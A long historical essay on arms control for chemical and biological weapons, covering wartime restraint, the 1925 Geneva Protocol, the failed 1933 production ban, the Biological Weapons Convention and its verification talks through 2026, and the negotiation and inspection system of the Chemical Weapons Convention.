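Price and Tannenwald argue that leaders feared retaliation with gas more than retaliation with incendiary bombs, which burned whole cities, because decades of argument and treaty-making had set gas apart as illegitimate. If they are right, leaders would have treated the use of gas as a special kind of political decision, even when it offered a military advantage. The American government did so in December 1942, when it reserved the decision to use gas, even in retaliation, for the president.

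The taboo on using gas was not absolute. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* analyses a survey of American soldiers in Hawaii in 1944, in which 24 per cent favoured using gas first against Japan and 67 per cent only in retaliation. The majority view closely matched the Protocol, which the reservations had turned into a promise not to use gas first. In American opinion polls, support for gassing Japan was 23 per cent in September 1944 and 40 per cent in June 1945, although the second question was about using gas to reduce American casualties.

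The fact that gas was not used in the war also strengthened the taboo afterwards. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (Price, 1995) cites a 1990 Senate hearing on Iraq at which participants took Hitler's failure to use gas as proof of how reprehensible it was, though nobody present knew his reasons. Later restraint therefore cannot all be credited to the 1925 Protocol.

Leaders' personal feelings about gas explain less. Roosevelt hated it, and his staff assumed that he would reject any proposal to use it first. After he died in April 1945, planners began to discuss first use more freely, but nobody put the question to his successor, Harry Truman, which suggests that Roosevelt's dislike had not been decisive. Hitler had been injured by British mustard gas in 1918 and disliked the weapon, yet Robinson reports inconclusive evidence that he authorised its use in the last months of the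 Second World War. Churchill had no such aversion, but Britain did not use gas under him as prime minister either. The International Churchill Society (2013) quotes him complaining in the War Office, just after the First World War, of "squeamishness about the use of gas", although he mainly had disabling agents in mind.

The explanations are more compatible than their proponents' disagreements suggest. Most officers did not want gas, so they seldom proposed it. When someone did, usually because his country was in danger, fear of retaliation normally stopped him. Law and public disgust had their main effect earlier, when they helped keep gas a minor part of military planning.

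### What the Protocol added

Britain and France declared on 3 September 1939, the day they went to war, that they would observe the Protocol, and Germany gave a similar assurance that month. Because they could refer to an existing treaty, they did not have to negotiate a new rule in the first days of the war. Hitler had already warned on 1 September that Germany would use gas against anyone who used it. The exchange of assurances also suited him militarily, because his fast-moving columns would have been vulnerable to gas.

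Such declarations also constrained the governments that made them. When Churchill promised in May 1942 to answer a German gas attack on the Soviet Union as if it were an attack on Britain, he also repeated that Britain would not use this "odious weapon" first. Anyone who wanted Britain to use gas first would have had to persuade him to break a public promise. Two years later, Churchill himself was prepared to consider breaking it.

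The Protocol probably had more influence on doctrine and budgets. A war ministry could justify gas masks, and a modest stock for retaliation, much more easily than an arsenal big enough to begin a gas war. Robinson finds that before the war most training covered only defence, and that instructors gave it grudgingly. Price cites a post-war German account as evidence that legal restraints were at least part of the reason Germany gave gas a low priority. This effect is hard to separate from the others, because officers who disliked gas already had little reason to ask for money for it.

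Robinson calls the legal constraints "virtually irrelevant" to the immediate decisions of the war, because other constraints were so strong. He thinks the law mattered because it slowed the acceptance of gas as a standard weapon, which left armies unprepared to use it. The United States complicates this argument because it showed similar restraint without being a party to the Protocol, although since 1927 the State Department had considered the country morally bound not to use gas first.

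### How retaliation became a reason to build

The right to retaliate gave war ministries a lawful reason to stock gas, and Robinson notes that the stocks could pass as "a sanction of the treaty". By the end of 1939 each of the main belligerents suspected that its enemies were ready to use gas first. They then used each other's programmes to justify their own, and stocks grew quickly from about 1941.

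American planning in 1945 shows how easily preparing to retaliate with gas could turn into preparing to use it first. The planned invasion of Japan required large stocks of gas in the Pacific in case the Japanese used theirs, and shipping the American stocks there would have taken about 48 shiploads. Some planners questioned using so many ships to prepare for a gas attack that might never happen, and asked why the United States should wait for Japan to begin. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, thought that deciding to send the extra gas would amount to deciding to use it.

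The Protocol also did nothing to stop the development of deadlier agents. German chemists discovered the first nerve agents, tabun in 1936 and sarin in 1938. They disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles and can kill within minutes. The discovery was accidental, but the wish to be ready for a gas war gave Germany a reason to produce them. The Allies learned of them for certain only when they captured tabun weapons in April 1945. According to Robinson, nerve agents revived military interest in gas after the war, especially once chemists found the even more potent V-agents in the 1950s.

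The victors kept some of the weapons they found. American forces captured 102,857 long tons of German chemical weapons and shipped about 30,000 tons out of Germany, including nearly 8,000 to Britain. Britain kept large numbers of tabun bombs for a decade, then sank 13,000 tons of them at sea in 1955–56. It dumped its last wartime mustard gas and phosgene weapons in 1956–57. Britain still had its reservation to the Protocol when it disposed of these weapons, so reserving the right to retaliate did not force a state to keep an arsenal, especially if its main ally had plenty of gas.

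### The price of giving the arsenals up

By weight, the American stock was probably at its largest in 1945. The best figures for the Cold War are for the stocks left at its end. Under the 1993 convention, Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of agent inherited from the Soviet Union, and the United States declared about 28,000. Both stocks may have been larger earlier in the Cold War. Much of each consisted of nerve agents, which kill in far smaller doses than the mustard gas and phosgene of the Second World War, so the lower tonnage did not make the stocks less dangerous.

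These arsenals made it harder to agree on a ban on production and stockpiling. The superpowers had to give up weapons their generals counted on to deter a gas attack, and trust a rival to do the same, while a government without nerve agents would only have had to promise not to make them. A small hidden stock of nerve agent could also do more damage than a similar amount of mustard gas, so each side had reason to demand more intrusive inspections.

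Getting rid of the weapons had become harder too. Between 1945 and 1948 Britain sank some 175,000 tons of them, many German. By 1979, when SIPRI brought together thirty experts from 14 countries, disposal had become a technical and political problem of its own. *Chemical weapons* (SIPRI, 1980), the proceedings of that meeting, covers converting weapons plants, verifying destruction, and the hazards to workers and the environment.

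The Protocol did not create the rivalry behind these arsenals, and the United States built the largest known wartime stock without being a party. Governments might have stored just as much gas without a ban on its use. But the right to retaliate gave them a lasting reason to keep their stocks and replace them as they aged. The Pugwash Newsletter (April 1982), published by an international movement of scientists, reported that American–Soviet talks on chemical weapons were at a standstill. The United States had accused the Soviet Union of complicity in gas attacks in Afghanistan, Cambodia and Laos, and had decided to produce binary weapons, which mix two less toxic chemicals to form a nerve agent on the way to the target. The Soviet Union denied the accusations and called them an excuse for chemical rearmament.

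## From the failed production ban of 1933 to the Biological Weapons Convention

The delegates of 1925 left the question of production to a general disarmament conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932. Some sixty states took part, including the United States and the Soviet Union, which did not then belong to the League of Nations. Within fourteen months the conference had drafted a ban on making and possessing chemical weapons, but the draft never became a treaty. The first worldwide production ban was the Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, which covered germs and toxins but not gas.

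### What the experts thought they could ban

The conference hoped to abolish whole types of weapon, and looked for those that were especially offensive, effective against a country's defences or dangerous to civilians. A special committee on chemical and bacterial weapons disagreed about whether gas helped attackers more than defenders, but agreed that it threatened civilians and decided that this was reason enough to include it. In June 1932 the American president, Herbert Hoover, proposed abolishing chemical warfare along with tanks and bombers.

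The harder question was how to stop states preparing for gas warfare in peacetime. Experts from ten countries, including Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States, worked on it from 17 November to 13 December 1932. Their reply to the conference, published by the League of Nations, shows that gas warfare needed little special equipment. Most gas shells in the First World War were ordinary shells with a different filling. Armies fired them from ordinary guns, and an aeroplane that could carry explosives could also carry gas. Even the special gas shells could hold smoke, which was legal.

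The experts also rejected a ban on gas masks. Troops who released gas from cylinders needed masks, but those who fired shells or dropped bombs did not, so a ban would have hurt victims more than attackers. Factories also used masks. Testing masks required some poison gas, but far less than an attack would. The experts suggested an international information service on protection to help countries with weak technical organisations keep up.

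The conference's steering body had asked for a comparison of two systems of supervision. The first would have limited each country's chemical output or stocks. The second would have left industry free and prohibited only the intention to use its products for war. Inspectors would have had to infer that intention from signs such as government interference in running a factory, abnormally large output or abnormal stocks.

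According to *Chemical Warfare* (1933), a report in New Zealand's Hokitika Guardian, the experts concluded that supervision through trade statistics and factory inspections would at best delay chemical warfare. They thought it impossible to prevent preparations for germ warfare.

### The 1933 draft and the general purpose criterion

On 16 March 1933 Britain put a complete draft of a disarmament treaty before the conference. The chemical section was largely the conference's own work. British officials had mistakenly used an outdated version, which they replaced with the drafting committee's later text in the League of Nations' *Corrigendum to Document Conf. D.157* (1933).

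Article 51 of the corrected text prohibited all preparations for chemical, incendiary or bacterial warfare "in time of peace as in time of war". Under Article 52, states could not make, import, export or possess anything suited exclusively to chemical or incendiary warfare, apart from small quantities for research and for testing protective equipment. They could still make and trade substances that also had peaceful uses, unless they intended to use them in violation of the treaty. Armies could not train in using any of these weapons.

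The rule on intent is an early form of the general purpose criterion, which bans a substance according to why someone holds it. Under such a rule, chlorine is legal at a waterworks but becomes a weapon when it is held in cylinders for release over a trench. The ban needs no list of forbidden chemicals, and it covers compounds discovered later as soon as somebody prepares to fight with them.

In slides on The Trench (2018), Zanders traces the idea to the special committee's first report, of May 1932. In *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, also on The Trench, he argues that the Protocol made the idea possible. Before 1925 the law contained no general ban on using gas, so diplomats had no forbidden purpose to separate illegal production from legal production. The wording of Article 52 supports him, since it defines illegal intent as intent to break the ban on use. But the 1933 draft contained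 its own ban on use, in Articles 47 and 48. A production ban therefore needed a ban on use beside it, but not necessarily an earlier one like the Protocol's.

The new ban on use was also broader than the Protocol's. It protected all states, including those that had not joined, and applied in any war "whatever its character". It explicitly named tear gas and irritants. It kept the right to retaliate with chemical or incendiary weapons, but not with germs, on conditions to be agreed later. This right was hard to reconcile with the ban on possession, because a victim without stocks could retaliate only by turning its civilian chemical industry over to war production, which was possible for Germany but not for Ethiopia.

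The League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933) would have let states complain about illegal preparations to a Permanent Disarmament Commission, on which every party had a seat. The commission could have ordered an investigation on a party's territory by a vote of two-thirds of its members, so the accused state could not have blocked it alone. If a government reported a gas attack, investigators could have been appointed at once, if necessary through the senior foreign diplomat in its capital. Ethiopia asked the League for an inquiry less than three years later but never got one.

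The draft had gaps. It gave states three years to destroy two-thirds of their heaviest guns and tanks but set no timetable for destroying chemical stocks. The detailed ban on possession did not mention germ cultures, which only the general ban on preparations covered. The bans on using and preparing these weapons had no time limit, and states could not suspend them in wartime. However, the procedure for investigating attacks would have expired with most of the treaty after five years.

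### Why the conference collapsed

The conference voted unanimously on 27 March 1933 to base its work on the British draft, as Foreign Secretary Sir John Simon told Parliament the next day (Hansard, 1933). Japan gave notice on the day of the vote that it was leaving the League.

The main dispute was about the German army. Germany demanded equality with its neighbours, and the British draft would have allowed Germany and France 200,000 soldiers each at home, and France another 200,000 overseas. The draft would also have replaced the military clauses of the Treaty of Versailles, including the ban on German poison gas. France would not reduce its forces without a firm promise of help against a German attack, and Adolf Hitler, who had become chancellor in January, intended to rearm. Germany left both the conference and the League in October 1933, and the conference broke up the following year.

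This quarrel had little to do with gas, but the articles on gas were in the same treaty as the tables of troop numbers and failed with them. In 1925 the delegates had saved their ban on use by moving it from the arms-trade treaty into a separate document, but nobody did the same for the production ban of 1933.

According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*, a successful conference would have led to a comprehensive chemical ban. The draft supports that view on the legal question, but it is much less certain that such a ban would have survived the 1930s. Japan was already making mustard gas on Okunoshima, Germany was about to rearm in breach of a treaty it had already accepted, and the conference's experts doubted that inspectors could find hidden production.

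### General disarmament again, 1945 to 1967

After the Second World War, governments again included chemical and biological weapons in much broader disarmament plans. In January 1946 the first resolution of the UN General Assembly set the goal of eliminating atomic weapons and all other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". In 1948 a UN commission included lethal chemical and biological weapons in that category. The United States and the Soviet Union each presented a plan for general and complete disarmament in 1962, but neither plan became a treaty. Both would have abolished these weapons in stages, along with missiles and most of the armed forces.

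The major powers accepted no ban on their own production in these years. As in 1919, production bans applied to defeated countries. West Germany, for example, promised in 1954 not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory.

Governments had tied the subject to general disarmament, so a ban on making anthrax bombs had to wait for agreement on nuclear missiles and on inspection of the superpowers' territory. They also had little reason to hurry, because nuclear weapons seemed far more dangerous. By the 1960s they had begun to negotiate disarmament measures one at a time. They banned most nuclear tests in 1963 and agreed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, which left the Geneva disarmament committee time for other weapons.

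### How biological weapons got a treaty

By then, American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had revived public debate about the Protocol. Soon afterwards, SIPRI described a "rising tide of concern" in the United States that led to congressional hearings and a presidential policy review. A group of experts appointed by the UN secretary-general also reported on the effects of chemical and biological weapons.

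In 1968 Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons to supplement the Protocol, leaving chemical weapons for later. The Soviet Union and its allies objected to separating the two. Richard Nixon helped the British plan in November 1969, when he announced the end of the offensive biological programme that the United States had run since 1943. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. In early 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

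His decision also made a treaty easier for the United States to accept. A government that plans to deter germ attacks with its own germ weapons needs to know whether its rival has destroyed its stocks. The United States no longer relied on such weapons and had a nuclear arsenal, so it could sign a ban that it could not verify.

In March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies dropped their objection and submitted a draft on biological weapons. On 5 August the American and Soviet delegations presented separate but identical texts. The Convention opened for signature less than two and a half years after Nixon's announcement. It entered into force in 1975, once 22 states had ratified it, including Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States.

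### How the Convention completes the Protocol

Under Article I, each party promises never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This is the general purpose criterion again, but it improves on the 1933 draft, which would have made an accuser show what a government intended. The test is now whether a peaceful purpose can justify what the government has, so an unexplained tonne of anthrax is itself evidence of a breach. The article also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

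Other articles cover activities the Protocol had left legal. Article II requires parties to destroy their stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes, and Article III forbids them to transfer such weapons or help anyone else get them.

Article I of the Convention does not mention use. The negotiators regarded the Protocol as having already banned it, and Article VIII of the Convention preserves every state's obligations under the Protocol. At their 1996 review conference, the parties reaffirmed that using biological weapons would also violate the Convention. The reservations to the Protocol lost most of their practical effect for biological weapons, since a party to the Convention that claimed a right to retaliate with plague could no longer lawfully keep any for that purpose.

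| Question | Protocol, 1925 | British draft, 1933 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Chemical and bacteriological | Chemical, incendiary and bacterial | Biological and toxin |
| Use in war | Banned between parties | Banned against any state | Not mentioned in Article I; parties treat it as a violation |
| Making and keeping | Legal | Banned, in detail only for chemical and incendiary weapons | Banned |
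| Dual-use materials | No rule | Illegal if held with intent to break the ban on use | Illegal in types or quantities without a peaceful justification |
| Suspected breaches | No procedure | Investigation on the accused state's territory by two-thirds vote | Consultation, or a complaint to the UN Security Council |

The purpose test is particularly weak in biology because defensive work can resemble weapons work. A laboratory that develops vaccines needs dangerous microbes, and a government that wants to know how an attack would work may be tempted to build the weapon. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. One of them, Clear Vision, aimed to build a working bomb that could scatter biological agents. The American government called the work defensive. Several international lawyers replied that Article I lets states hold microbes for peaceful and protective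 purposes but makes no such exception for munitions.

### What the missing inspections cost

The Convention has no inspectors, no required declarations and no organisation of its own to check compliance. Earlier drafts had contained limited procedures for dealing with suspected breaches, but the negotiators removed them. Some countries tried to restore them when the text reached the General Assembly in 1971, and Sweden led another attempt in 1980, but both attempts failed. Cold War distrust was one reason for the omission, and another was a widespread belief that such a ban would be hard to verify and did not need verification.

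A state that suspects a violation can consult the other parties under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Any of the Council's five permanent members, which included the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation, a power the League's 1933 draft had given to no state.

The Soviet Union was one of the Convention's three depositaries, the governments that hold its official documents, but it violated the Convention from the start. Its biological weapons programme dated from the 1920s and expanded greatly at about the time the country signed the Convention. Much of the expansion took place inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation. At its height the programme employed up to 65,000 people at several hundred sites. The programme made weapons from the agents of smallpox, plague, anthrax, tularaemia and Marburg fever, among others.

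In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 65 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later established that anthrax had escaped into the air from a nearby military laboratory, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted that military work was the cause. Inhaled anthrax damages the body differently from anthrax in food, so inspectors with a right of access could have tested the official story by having doctors examine the victims promptly. No state made a formal complaint to the Security Council.

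The outside world learned the size of the programme from defectors, including Vladimir Pasechnik, a director within Biopreparat. The American and British leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, with this information. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on visits to one another's sites. David Kelly, a British expert who took part, thought the visits had produced evidence of Soviet violations from 1975 to 1991, but that the arrangement had "failed dramatically" because Russia never fully accounted for what it had inherited. In 2021 the US State Department still assessed that Russia had an offensive programme.

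Iraq offers some evidence of how much inspections would have changed. It signed the Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, as a condition of the ceasefire after the Gulf War, and by then it had put anthrax and botulinum toxin into bombs and missile warheads. UN inspectors had far stronger powers there than any ordinary treaty would give them, yet Iraq obstructed and deceived them, and admitted the offensive programme only in 1995. Routine visits to declared laboratories might therefore have missed much of Biopreparat. But they would have made it riskier to hide so large a programme in civilian institutes, and given other governments grounds to ask questions long before the first defector arrived.

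Insisting on inspections in 1971 could also have meant no treaty, because the Soviet Union was then expanding the programme that inspectors would have been looking for. The Convention did at least force the Soviet Union to hide that programme, and no government now claims a right to have biological weapons. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings, argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the Convention has played a major part in keeping such weapons from spreading widely. That is plausible, though armies also had other reasons to avoid them, since they act slowly and may infect the side that uses them.

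### The verification protocol of 2001

The parties first tried to make up for the lack of inspections by exchanging information. In 1986 they agreed to report every year on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The reports are not legally required, and the share of parties that submit them has remained only slightly above half.

After the Cold War the parties tried again to agree on inspections. A group of experts examined 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993, and a second group began negotiating a binding agreement in 1995. The second group planned an international organisation whose inspectors would regularly visit declared biological sites and investigate suspicious ones. Over 24 sessions, governments disagreed about how intrusive inspections could be and whether countries with advanced industries could keep restricting their exports. In March 2001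 the chairman circulated a 210-page compromise.

The administration of President George W. Bush rejected the proposed agreement and its whole approach in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that it would not improve compliance and would harm national security and commercial interests. Critics such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson thought the decision undermined efforts against biological weapons while Washington was warning about Iraq.

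The American argument resembled the one the League's experts had made about chemical factories in 1932. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a government can clean it before inspectors arrive. This is a good reason not to treat a clean inspection as proof of compliance, but a weaker one for having no inspections, since even those experts had thought that supervision might delay a violator.

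### Where verification stands in December 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in December 2022, when the parties created a working group to strengthen the Convention. The group first met in March 2023, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) reports that the seventh session, in December 2025, ended without agreement on a final report and that the group extended its work into 2026.

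The group works by consensus, so any delegation can block it. At its ninth session, in August 2026, it edited a draft that marked formally agreed text in green and informally accepted text in yellow. On the first day the chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, expected to turn yellow passages green quickly. But several delegations objected in public to wording they had accepted in private, and he sent everyone home early. By the end of the week, 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow. Even the green passages are provisional until the group adopts the whole report.

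Verification was among the unresolved subjects. According to CBW Events, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all parties. Russia and Iran had objected to parts of the draft at earlier sessions. By the last day, delegates had settled almost all of the list of topics that another working group might cover in future verification talks. The draft would also create a body to advise on scientific developments and another to promote peaceful cooperation, but adopting it would not start laboratory inspections.

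Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists the tenth session, the last before the group's mandate expires, for 7 to 11 December 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, opened it by appealing for consensus so that the report could go to the review conference in 2027. He warned that artificial intelligence and biotechnology were making biological weapons more accessible, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

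Some delegates have privately begun to wonder whether another forum would work better if the group fails. Guthrie thinks the 1925 Protocol would be the obvious choice, since its scope would cover investigating alleged attacks and obtaining the scientific advice to do so. It also has no article on peaceful cooperation, so governments would not have to balance such investigations against demands for trade and technology. But the Protocol bans only use, so investigators working under it would have no basis for inspecting a secret laboratory before an attack.

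## How the Chemical Weapons Convention was reached in 1993

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 left chemical weapons for a later treaty. Many governments feared that treaty would never come, so the negotiators added Article IX, which commits the parties to continue talks on chemical weapons "in good faith". The Chemical Weapons Convention that eventually followed is much more demanding than the 1972 one because it has its own inspectors and covers private industry as well as armies.

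### Years of talk and years of drafting

For most of the 1970s, delegations to the Geneva disarmament committee exchanged ideas without negotiating a common text. Kenyon, in *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*, counts some 60 working papers between 1972 and 1978, including three draft treaties. In 1972 the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a treaty modeled on the biological convention, which had no inspections. Japan suggested in 1974 that states could exempt some chemicals from the ban until inspection methods improved. Britain's 1976 draft included declarations and on-site inspections, which Western governments insisted on and the Soviet bloc rejected.

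This disagreement may also have been convenient, because many officers thought that chemical weapons, unlike biological ones, had some military value, and they did not want to give them up. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to the talks written for the UN's disarmament research institute, is sceptical of the official arguments about verification.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to hold their own talks, began them in 1976 and broke them off in 1980 as relations worsened. They never produced the joint draft they had promised, but they agreed that a treaty should cover all chemical weapons and give states ten years to destroy their stocks. They also accepted on-site inspections by request, though the inspected state could refuse them.

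The Geneva committee set up a working group on chemical weapons in 1980 and in 1984 gave it a mandate to negotiate a treaty. From then on, delegates worked on a single "rolling text", with disputed passages in square brackets and reservations in footnotes.

| Period | What governments did about chemical weapons | Joint drafting of a production ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1925–1931 | League committees studied technical questions | No |
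| 1932–1933 | The disarmament conference wrote detailed articles | Yes |
| 1934–1967 | War, then plans for general disarmament | No |
| 1968–1979 | Papers and rival drafts in Geneva; superpower talks from 1976 | No |
| 1980–1983 | A working group prepared the ground | Preparation only |
| 1984–1992 | A committee negotiated the rolling text | Yes |

By this count, governments spent only about ten of the 67 years between the Protocol and the finished Convention writing a production ban together.

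### Gas in the Iran–Iraq war

While diplomats were drafting the convention, Iraq was using gas on a scale not seen since the Second World War. Iran reported attacks from 1981, and by 1984 Iraq was using gas heavily to stop Iranian offensives. UN experts found mustard gas and a nerve agent, probably tabun. According to Kenyon, the gas was effective partly because Iran could provide modern protective equipment to only a small proportion of its front-line troops.

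Later in the war, Iraq increasingly used chemical weapons against civilians, notably at Sardasht in Iran in 1987 and in the Iraqi Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988. Casualty figures are uncertain, but estimates of Iranian casualties from these weapons run to tens of thousands, and most estimates of the deaths at Halabja range from 3,000 to 5,000.

Iran and Iraq were both parties to the Protocol. Iran had joined without reservations, while Iraq had kept the right to retaliate. Iraq usually denied using gas, but sometimes admitted it and said that Iran had used gas first. That claim, if true, would have been a legal defence under Iraq's reservation, but the UN's evidence pointed to Iraq.

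### How the UN came to investigate

The UN had to create its own procedure for investigating violations of the Protocol, beginning with the American accusations against the Soviet Union over Afghanistan, Laos and Cambodia. In December 1980 the General Assembly asked the secretary-general to investigate. None of the three countries admitted his team, so it interviewed alleged victims in Pakistan and Thailand. The team could neither prove the allegations nor dismiss them.

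Two years later, the Assembly asked the secretary-general to prepare for further inquiries by drawing up procedures and listing experts and laboratories he could call on. The Soviet bloc voted against this. Opponents argued that the UN was neither a party to the Protocol nor its depositary, and that Western governments would use inquiries for propaganda. Supporters replied that most states now regarded the ban on use as customary law, and that the UN could properly look into violations because nearly every state belonged to it. Investigators could therefore apply the Protocol's ban, but the Protocol did not give them the power to enter a country.

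Iran, as the victim, was willing to let in the UN secretary-general's experts. He sent missions in 1984, 1986 and 1987, and four more in 1988. In 1985 he relied on a Spanish doctor who examined wounded Iranians in European hospitals. The missions' success and a change in Soviet policy on inspections ended the dispute over his role. The General Assembly renewed his mandate by consensus in 1987, which is probably why Zanders dates the mechanism from that year.

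The political response was much weaker. The 1984 report did not say who had used the gas, and the 1985 report identified only the victims' nationality. The Security Council did not pass a resolution devoted to chemical weapons until May 1988. On 26 August, six days after the ceasefire, it unanimously adopted Resolution 620, which condemned the use of chemical weapons, encouraged the secretary-general to investigate future allegations and called for stricter export controls. The Council promised to consider "appropriate and effective measures" if anyone used them again, but imposed no penalty for past attacks. Iraq went on using gas against its Kurdish population after the ceasefire and refused to admit a UN team.

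Unlike Ethiopia, Iran obtained inquiries into the chemical attacks against it. Bernauer counts eight conclusive reports, but the attacks continued until the war ended. Other governments did not have to act on an inquiry's findings, although the findings could make the attacks harder to deny.

### The Paris conference of January 1989

President Ronald Reagan proposed a conference to restore the Protocol's authority, and France, as its depositary, invited every interested state to Paris. Representatives of 149 states met from 7 to 11 January 1989. They condemned the use of chemical weapons, reaffirmed the Protocol, endorsed the secretary-general's investigations and called for an early treaty banning the weapons altogether. Eleven states joined the Protocol, and two withdrew their reservations.

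The organisers had agreed in advance not to single out Iraq, because they wanted all the important countries to attend. The final declaration therefore condemned violations without naming Iraq. Some Arab governments argued that they could not give up chemical weapons while Israel had nuclear ones, but the nuclear powers kept this link out of the declaration.

The conference had little immediate effect on the drafting. Bernauer reports no significant progress in the first part of the 1989 session and none all year on the main political disputes. The war probably mattered more than the declaration. Negotiators had seen from it that gas was still useful against a poorly protected enemy, and Kenyon thinks pictures from Halabja helped build public support for a ban.

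### Inspections without a right of refusal

In April 1984 Vice-President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft treaty under which an international panel could order the inspection of any government site at 48 hours' notice. The inspected state could not refuse, but it could turn down inspections of purely private sites, an exception made because the US Constitution protects citizens against unreasonable searches. The Soviet Union objected that this would expose its state-owned factories more than American private ones. The Americans later widened the rule to include private plants that supplied the government.

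According to FAS's *CWC Timeline*, the Soviet Union dismissed the draft at once, but the draft became the basis of the negotiations. Soviet resistance weakened in stages. The government had agreed in 1982 that inspectors could watch it destroy its stocks, and in March 1987 it admitted for the first time that it had chemical weapons. That August, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze accepted mandatory inspections on demand. In October, Soviet officers showed their chemical munitions to delegates from 51 countries at the Shikhany military base. Bernauer attributes this shift mainly to political changes inside the Soviet Union and its allies.

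While the Soviet Union refused to accept unlimited inspections, Western governments could demand them without facing what they would mean for their own sites. Once the Soviet Union agreed, the United States began to worry. An American review warned that inspectors might learn military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, such as the design of stealth aircraft. Britain had tested ways of protecting such secrets in six practice inspections at highly sensitive sites. In 1991 it joined the United States, Australia and Japan in proposing more safeguards for the inspected state. Some negotiators saw this as a retreat from inspections anywhere at any time, but the proposal became the basis of the final text.

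### Giving up retaliation

States that had kept the right to retaliate under the Protocol worried about losing it, especially if some enemies stayed outside the new treaty. In 1987 France proposed that each state could keep making a limited "security stockpile" during the ten-year destruction period, but withdrew the idea after nearly every other delegation objected. In September 1989 Bush, by then president, offered to destroy 98 per cent of American stocks within eight years of the treaty's entry into force if the Soviet Union joined. He wanted to keep the last 2 per cent until every state capable of making chemical weapons had signed. The first part of the offer committed him to little new, since American law already required the army to destroy most of its old stock by 1997. His government also considered producing binary weapons even after the treaty took effect.

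In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing chemical weapons, cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes of agent each by the end of 2002 and let inspectors confirm the destruction. They would reduce those stocks to 500 tonnes each within eight years of the Convention's entry into force, and a conference would then decide whether they should destroy the rest. The agreement assured other governments that the two largest owners meant to destroy most of their chemical weapons.

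Bush settled this question on 13 May 1991, a few months after the Gulf War, in which American troops had faced an Iraqi army with chemical weapons. He promised that once the Convention was in force, the United States would not use chemical weapons for any reason, including retaliation, and would destroy its whole stock within ten years. Kenyon credits this reversal with making total destruction acceptable to the negotiators. Many states had attached reservations to the Protocol, but the Convention forbids reservations to its articles.

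### Why industry cooperated

The League's experts had doubted the value of inspecting the chemical industry, and by the 1980s it was far larger and, in the West, mostly private. Companies feared that inspectors would expose trade secrets. Even so, the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members accounted for about 90 per cent of American chemical production, endorsed a treaty in October 1987. It asked for protection of confidential information and opposed any widening of the planned inspections. According to Kenyon, companies supported the treaty partly because they did not want people to associate them with poison gas.

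The chemical industry gave practical as well as political help. The United States held a trial inspection at a private plant in February 1989, and other countries ran similar tests. That September, company representatives met officials from 66 states in Canberra and for the first time jointly promised to work for a complete ban. In response, the negotiators wrote strict confidentiality rules and let most plants report their output only in broad ranges.

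### The last compromises

In January 1992 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva told its negotiators to "continue and intensify" their work, according to its *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992). In June their German chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, circulated a complete draft with his own compromises wherever governments still disagreed. One of the hardest disputes was over seats on the new organisation's 41-member Executive Council.

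The Convention also dealt with most of the old argument about what "other gases" meant in the 1925 Protocol. It forbids armies to use riot control agents such as tear gas "as a method of warfare", though police may still use them. The United States would not accept a ban on herbicides, so the Convention mentions them only in its preamble.

The conference sent the text to the UN on 3 September 1992, and 130 states signed it at a meeting in Paris that began on 13 January 1993. The Convention would take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification. Hungary was the 65th state to ratify, on 31 October 1996. After a long fight in the Senate, the United States ratified on 25 April 1997, four days before the Convention entered into force. Russia ratified that November.

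### How the inspections work

Each party had 30 days after joining to declare its chemical weapons, the plants that made them and the relevant parts of its civilian industry. The Convention's ban follows the general purpose criterion, but it also sorts particular chemicals into three lists, called schedules, to decide which civilian plants need the closest monitoring.

| Category | Examples | When a plant must declare | Inspection |
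|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons with almost no peaceful use | Nerve agents, mustard gas, ricin | All production; one main facility per country may make up to a tonne a year | Regular inspections and monitoring instruments at that facility |
| Schedule 2: limited peaceful use | Thiodiglycol, used in printing inks and to make mustard gas | From 1 kilogram to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Routine inspections |
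| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | More than 30 tonnes a year | Randomly chosen sites |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | More than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Randomly chosen sites |

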